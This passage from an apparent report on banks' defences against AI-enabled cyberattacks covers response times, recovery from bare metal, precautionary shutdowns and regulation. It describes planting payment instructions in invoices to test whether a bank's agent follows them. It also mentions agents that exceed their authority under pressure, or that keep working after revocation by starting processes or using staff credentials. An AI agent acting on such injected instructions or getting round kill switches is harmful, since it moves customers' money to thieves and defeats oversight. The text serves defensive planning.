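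If the bank runs its own AI agents, the test should include them. Testers can hide payment instructions in an invoice or a customer's complaint and see whether an agent follows them, using an account the bank controls in place of a thief's. They can also check whether staff notice, and whether blocking the agent stops the payments it has already queued.

The bank has to devise its own tests of whether an agent will exceed its authority under pressure, because studying criminals and spies won't reveal these scenarios. For instance, it could give the agent an urgent invoice whose only approver is on holiday. The agent behaves safely if it reports that it can't complete the task.

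### The race against settlement

If the invoice agent sends money to a thief, the company has to notice, revoke the agent's credentials, hold or recall its payments, continue the work by hand and then rebuild anything the thief may have accessed. The order matters because investigating before revoking the credentials gives the thief more time to use the agent.

In a hypothetical but fairly good response, an alert reaches the clerk on call after one minute. The clerk reads it 15 minutes later, blocks the agent in two minutes and gets through to the bank after another 12. The whole response takes half an hour, while an instant euro transfer settles within ten seconds.

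| How the company finds out | Time | Instant transfer | Ordinary transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gateway refuses the payment | Under a second | Never leaves | Never leaves |
| An alert reaches a clerk | 30 minutes | Settled, so only a recall remains | The bank may still be able to stop it |
| The clerk checks the account that evening | 8 hours | The money has probably moved on | May have settled |
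| The real supplier asks for its money | 30 days | Little hope | Little hope |

The company can slow the payment down, since it can't make its clerk 180 times faster. If the gateway holds every payment to a new account for two hours, a response that takes half an hour will finish before the money leaves. The hold has to be longer than the actual response time, so two hours would be too short at the weekend if nobody reads the alert until Monday.

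A payment cap limits how much a thief can take each day, and a fast response prevents losses on later days. A thief who can send €60,000 a minute would take €1.8 million in half an hour from an account with no cap. With the cap of €300,000 a day, the thief reaches the limit in five minutes, long before the clerk reads the alert. Responding that day prevents the loss of another €300,000 the next day. With the lower cap for new payees, responding on the first day would cut the worst loss from €40,000 to €20,000.

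Revoking an agent's credentials may not stop it if it has started other programs or obtained a person's login. Reuters, citing unnamed people in the industry, reports that American banks are reviewing the "kill switches" that cut an agent off from other systems and identify the processes it created. The banks are also looking for ways to detect when an agent starts using an employee's credentials. They have shortened the time agents may work without a break and are writing plans for operating without agents.

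Whether such a plan is realistic depends on volume. The company pays about 48 invoices a working day, so at ten minutes each, one clerk could do the agent's work in eight hours. At the same rate, a bank whose agents handle 100,000 payments a day would need more than 2,000 clerks. The bank has to decide in advance which payments people will handle first, such as wages and payments that other banks are waiting for, and keep enough staff who still know how to process them.

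### Rebuilding from bare metal

After a serious intrusion, the bank can't assume that any of its software is free of tampering. An intruder with full control may have hidden a way back in, and restoring data onto the same machines would leave it there. In his August letter, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, Andrew Bailey called for firms to be able to restore critical systems and data "from 'bare metal'", which means starting with empty computers. Staff install the operating system, then the programs, then the settings, and load the data last.

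This is harder than restoring a backup because the bank needs clean copies of everything, including things people rarely think of as data. The passwords for the backup system may be stored on a server that no longer exists. The installation files may be with a cloud provider that is also down. Many companies keep their recovery instructions on the same network they would have to recover.

The other difficulty is how long recovery takes. If a bank has 5,000 servers and its staff can rebuild 200 a day, rebuilding them all takes 25 days. If it already knows that payments need only 100 of them, it could rebuild those first and resume payments the same day. The only convincing test is to build those 100 on spare machines from the offline copies, time the work and reconcile the restored balances with an independent record.

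The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI most immediate concern to global finance* compares the letter with a scenario in the British government's National Risk Register. In that scenario, attackers overwrite the hard drives of financial infrastructure, and restoring the systems could take years. It is a reasonable worst case for planners rather than a prediction.

Bailey also wants firms to prepare for several of them failing at once. A recovery plan that works for one bank may fail when other banks need the same help. Suppose a technology supplier has 100 client banks and ten repair teams, and each repair takes three days. If all 100 banks needed repairs, the first ten would get help immediately and the last ten would wait 27 days. The supplier might have promised each bank a response within hours, which could have been realistic if only that bank needed help.

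In *Short-Term Measures for Financial Institutions* (2026), Japan's Financial Services Agency asks banks to confirm that suppliers could install fixes for many clients at once, including at night and on holidays, and to plan for delays if they couldn't.

### Stopping a service before anyone attacks it

In the same document, the agency asks top executives to consider suspending important services when the danger is high, even before an attack has succeeded. Banks should set the criteria and procedures in advance. The agency issued the request on 22 May 2026 and suggested acting on it within about a month.

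The idea came from a working group of banks, officials and technology companies. Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes Financial System Shutdown in Mythos Attack* reports that the group imagined attackers using Mythos to find far more flaws than a bank could fix. CNA's *Japan bank lobby warns of potential service disruptions due to AI-enabled cyberattacks* reports that in June Masahiko Kato, who heads both Mizuho Bank and the Japanese banking lobby, said banks might suspend cash machines and other services to protect customers' assets. By September the banks' security staff were more pessimistic. 北山 (2026), in *銀行システム｢停止前夜｣､AIが暴く脆弱性と大量パッチ* in the business magazine Toyo Keizai, describes a sharp rise in published flaws and quotes the view that a deliberate stop could come at any time.

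CNA reports that some security specialists consider the reaction to Mythos overblown. The Financial Services Agency itself cited AISI's caveat about well-defended systems in its request.

A bank can at least calculate how likely a successful attack must be to justify shutting down online banking. Suppose a day without online banking costs €3 million and a successful attack would cost €200 million. Shutting down is then worthwhile if the chance of a successful attack that day is above 1.5%. But if the bank shuts down whenever the risk reaches 2%, about 49 of every 50 shutdown days will have prevented nothing, and it will be hard to persuade customers that the rule was sensible.

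Two British cases give an idea of what customers lose. On 24 July 2026 CAF Bank, which serves 14,000 charities, suspended online banking because of a flaw in its connections to another company's software. ThreatCluster's *CAF Bank Suspends Online Services Due to Security Vulnerability* (2026) reports that the charities struggled to pay wages and other urgent bills, although the bank described its core systems as secure. The suspension wasn't purely precautionary, because customers had reported suspicious activity on their accounts. It still gives a fair idea of the harm a precautionary suspension would do, because a charity that can't pay its staff is in the same trouble whether or not there was an attacker.

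Tesco Bank shut down only some services in November 2016, when thieves were already taking money from accounts. It blocked online transactions but left cash withdrawals, card payments with a PIN, direct debits and existing bill payments running, according to Digital Trends. Many customers complained anyway.

A bank can often block some activity instead of shutting down or staying fully open. The Financial Services Agency recommends virtual patching, in which a network filter blocks attempts to exploit a known flaw. The filter doesn't repair the flaw and may miss a new version of the attack, but it can give the bank time for a proper fix. A bank could also stop payments to new accounts and let other payments continue.

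Other banks may suffer the most harm from a stop. If 20 banks use the same faulty software and have similar criteria for stopping, they may all stop on the same afternoon, and the resulting shortage of payments would closely resemble the disruption they were trying to prevent. Supervisors therefore need to see the criteria before any bank uses them. A public stop could also start a bank run, as a false rumour might, so the bank should have an explanation ready that customers can check.

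### Law, expectation and advice

Much of what officials published in 2026 looks like new regulation, but little of it is law.

| Measure | Force | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Law in the EU | Managing technology risks, testing, reporting incidents and including set terms in supplier contracts |
| Rules for critical third parties | Law in the UK and EU | Oversight of designated suppliers |
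| Federal incident notification rule | Law in the US | Notice to the bank's main federal regulator within 36 hours |
| ECB letter, July 2026 | Supervisory expectation based on DORA | An action plan by 31 October |
| Japanese request, May 2026 | Supervisory expectation | Faster fixes and criteria for suspending services |
| UK joint statement, May 2026 | Reminder of existing rules and expectations | Stronger protection, detection and recovery |
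| Financial Stability Board's sound practices | Voluntary | Careful adoption of AI |

The ECB made the most concrete demand of the year, in a letter to banks. PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026) reports that 110 banks received the letter. They include the euro-area subsidiaries of JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley, according to Pape's *ECB tells banks*. Each bank had to say what it would improve, who was responsible, what resources they would get and when they would finish. In the short term, Buch wanted faster patching, better detection and checks on suppliers, with internet-facing systems first. Replacing obsolete technology and strengthening recovery could take longer.

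The letter creates no new legal duty, but a bank would be unwise to ignore it, because the ECB can turn its findings under DORA into binding decisions. Buch also moved an annual questionnaire on technology risk from September to February to give banks time for the work. The weakness is that the ECB asked for plans, and a bank can submit a well-written one on time without knowing how long it would take to rebuild its payment system. The ECB has promised to compare the plans and share what it learns, and those results will be more useful if they include measured recovery times.

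In the British statement, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury write that firms "should be taking active steps", and list what boards, security teams and buyers of software ought to do. They suggest automated defences that can keep pace with AI-driven attacks, and a check of the firm's insurance. But a footnote explains that the statement isn't meant to introduce new expectations. Firms' obligations come from older rules, which require them to identify their important services and set the longest tolerable disruption to each.

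In the United States, the recent changes have come mainly from the banks. The measures Reuters describes are their response to the attack on Hugging Face, and a bank could drop most of them without breaking a rule written for agents. Supervisors can still criticise weak controls under their general powers, and can examine some of the banks' technology suppliers.

Critical third parties have different legal duties in the UK and the EU. In the UK, designated suppliers have to test whether they can keep important services running, assess themselves every year and report serious incidents to regulators and clients. The EU's overseers can demand information, inspect a supplier and fine it for refusing to cooperate. Their security recommendations aren't binding on the supplier, but authorities can, as a last resort, make banks stop using it. GRC Report's *European Financial Regulators Back ESRB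 Warning on Frontier AI Cyber Risks* says that the overseers are already questioning the large providers about AI-enabled attacks. A bank also has leverage through its own contract because, as Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* notes, DORA prescribes some of the terms.

Taiwan has gone further than most in writing guidance specifically for agents. UDN's *銀行AI會失控嗎？* describes a consultation paper of 13 October that sorts agents into four risk levels by the data they can see, the effect of their actions and how much they can do alone. An agent that summarises complaints would rank lower than one that answers them. The regulator wants firms to be able to observe, limit, block, trace and undo what agents do. The consultation paper is not yet binding and has no date for a final version.

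### Do the existing rules suffice?

The argument for leaving the law unchanged is that it already covers the danger. DORA requires a bank to test its defences and recover its systems whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent. Buch writes that the new models "do not introduce entirely new risks" but make existing ones faster and larger, and that DORA's requirements are still valid. The EU's other financial supervisors are likewise working to clarify what they expect within the present framework, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026). A new law would take years, and a detailed one written for the models of 2026 might be out of date when it came into force in 2029.

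The European Systemic Risk Board (2026), which monitors threats to the EU financial system as a whole, calls DORA comprehensive. But it warns that AI has cut the time needed to turn a flaw into a working attack from days or weeks to minutes or hours. It says there is currently "no fully effective mitigation framework" if many institutions are hit at once. Software suppliers often get 90 days to fix a flaw before the person who found it publishes it, a custom that made sense when few people could find the flaw independently.

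DORA mostly requires each firm to protect itself and does less to address the risk that many firms fail at once. The EU already has a framework for authorities to share information and coordinate during a large cyber incident, the Board notes, but coordination doesn't increase the number of repair teams.

Supervisors could do a lot without new legislation. DORA lets them order more frequent penetration tests, and they are free to require that a test include the bank's agents. They could ask every bank to prove each year how fast it can rebuild its payment system on empty machines. New rules are more likely to be needed where existing ones don't apply, such as for AI developers that many banks use but no authority has designated as critical. The UK seems to be heading towards some change, since UK Finance (2026), the industry's trade body, expects the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation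 Authority to consult on managing cyber and technology risk.

Rules can also discourage good security practice. South Korean financial firms had been reluctant to scan for flaws with AI or install urgent fixes because they could be penalised for an accidental outage. The country's Financial Services Commission has now waived penalties for minor accidents. According to Asia Today's *AI 보안 테스트 중 전산장애 나도…경미하면 ‘면책’*, the waiver applies only if the firm did not cause the outage deliberately, losses stay below 100 million won (very roughly €60,000) and the systems are back within four hours. Firms must also have a recovery plan beforehand and compensate customers. Leaks of personal credit data remain punishable. The reform costs little, and other countries could copy it because firms everywhere face the same choice between patching quickly and testing thoroughly.

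### Missing reports and missing people

Under DORA, a firm must send a first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. A fuller report follows within three days and a final one about a month later. These deadlines are short by regulatory standards, but they start only once the firm notices the incident, which took OpenAI 11 days in the Hugging Face case.

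The threshold also leaves many attempted attacks unreported. If a bank's agent tries to pay a forbidden account and the gateway refuses, the bank has usually suffered no major incident and reports nothing. 200 banks could see the same attempt in a week without anyone learning that it is a campaign. The company with the invoice agent isn't a financial firm, so DORA's reporting duty doesn't apply to it even if it loses the whole €10 million.

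The reports supervisors do receive may lack the information they need about AI. The EU's form sorts causes into categories such as malicious action, human error and system failure. An agent that exceeds its authority doesn't fit any of these well, so different firms will choose different categories. Adding a question about whether an agent was involved and who was directing it would fix this. Supervisors could also accept short, anonymous reports of near misses, as aviation authorities have done for decades.

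Small firms would struggle even with perfect rules. The European Systemic Risk Board warns that the costs of defence are largely fixed, so they weigh most on the smallest institutions, and that the weakest link may affect the whole system. Having one person watch for alerts 168 hours a week takes about five employees, before allowing for holidays and illness. A large bank can easily afford this, but a small one may have only five people in its entire technology department.

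The ECB sent its letter only to the large banks it supervises directly, and DORA exempts the smallest firms from threat-led tests. South Korea's guidance is partly an attempt to help small and medium-sized firms, and was intended to be specific enough for them to use, according to 채, in *금융위, AI 보안 위협에 전산장애 면책·대응 가이드 마련 조치*. Japan's agency encourages firms to share what they learn through an industry group. Neither measure provides small firms with staff to respond to an attack at night. Most will have to buy that service from an outside company, and if hundreds of them choose the same one, supervisors will have another critical third party to watch.
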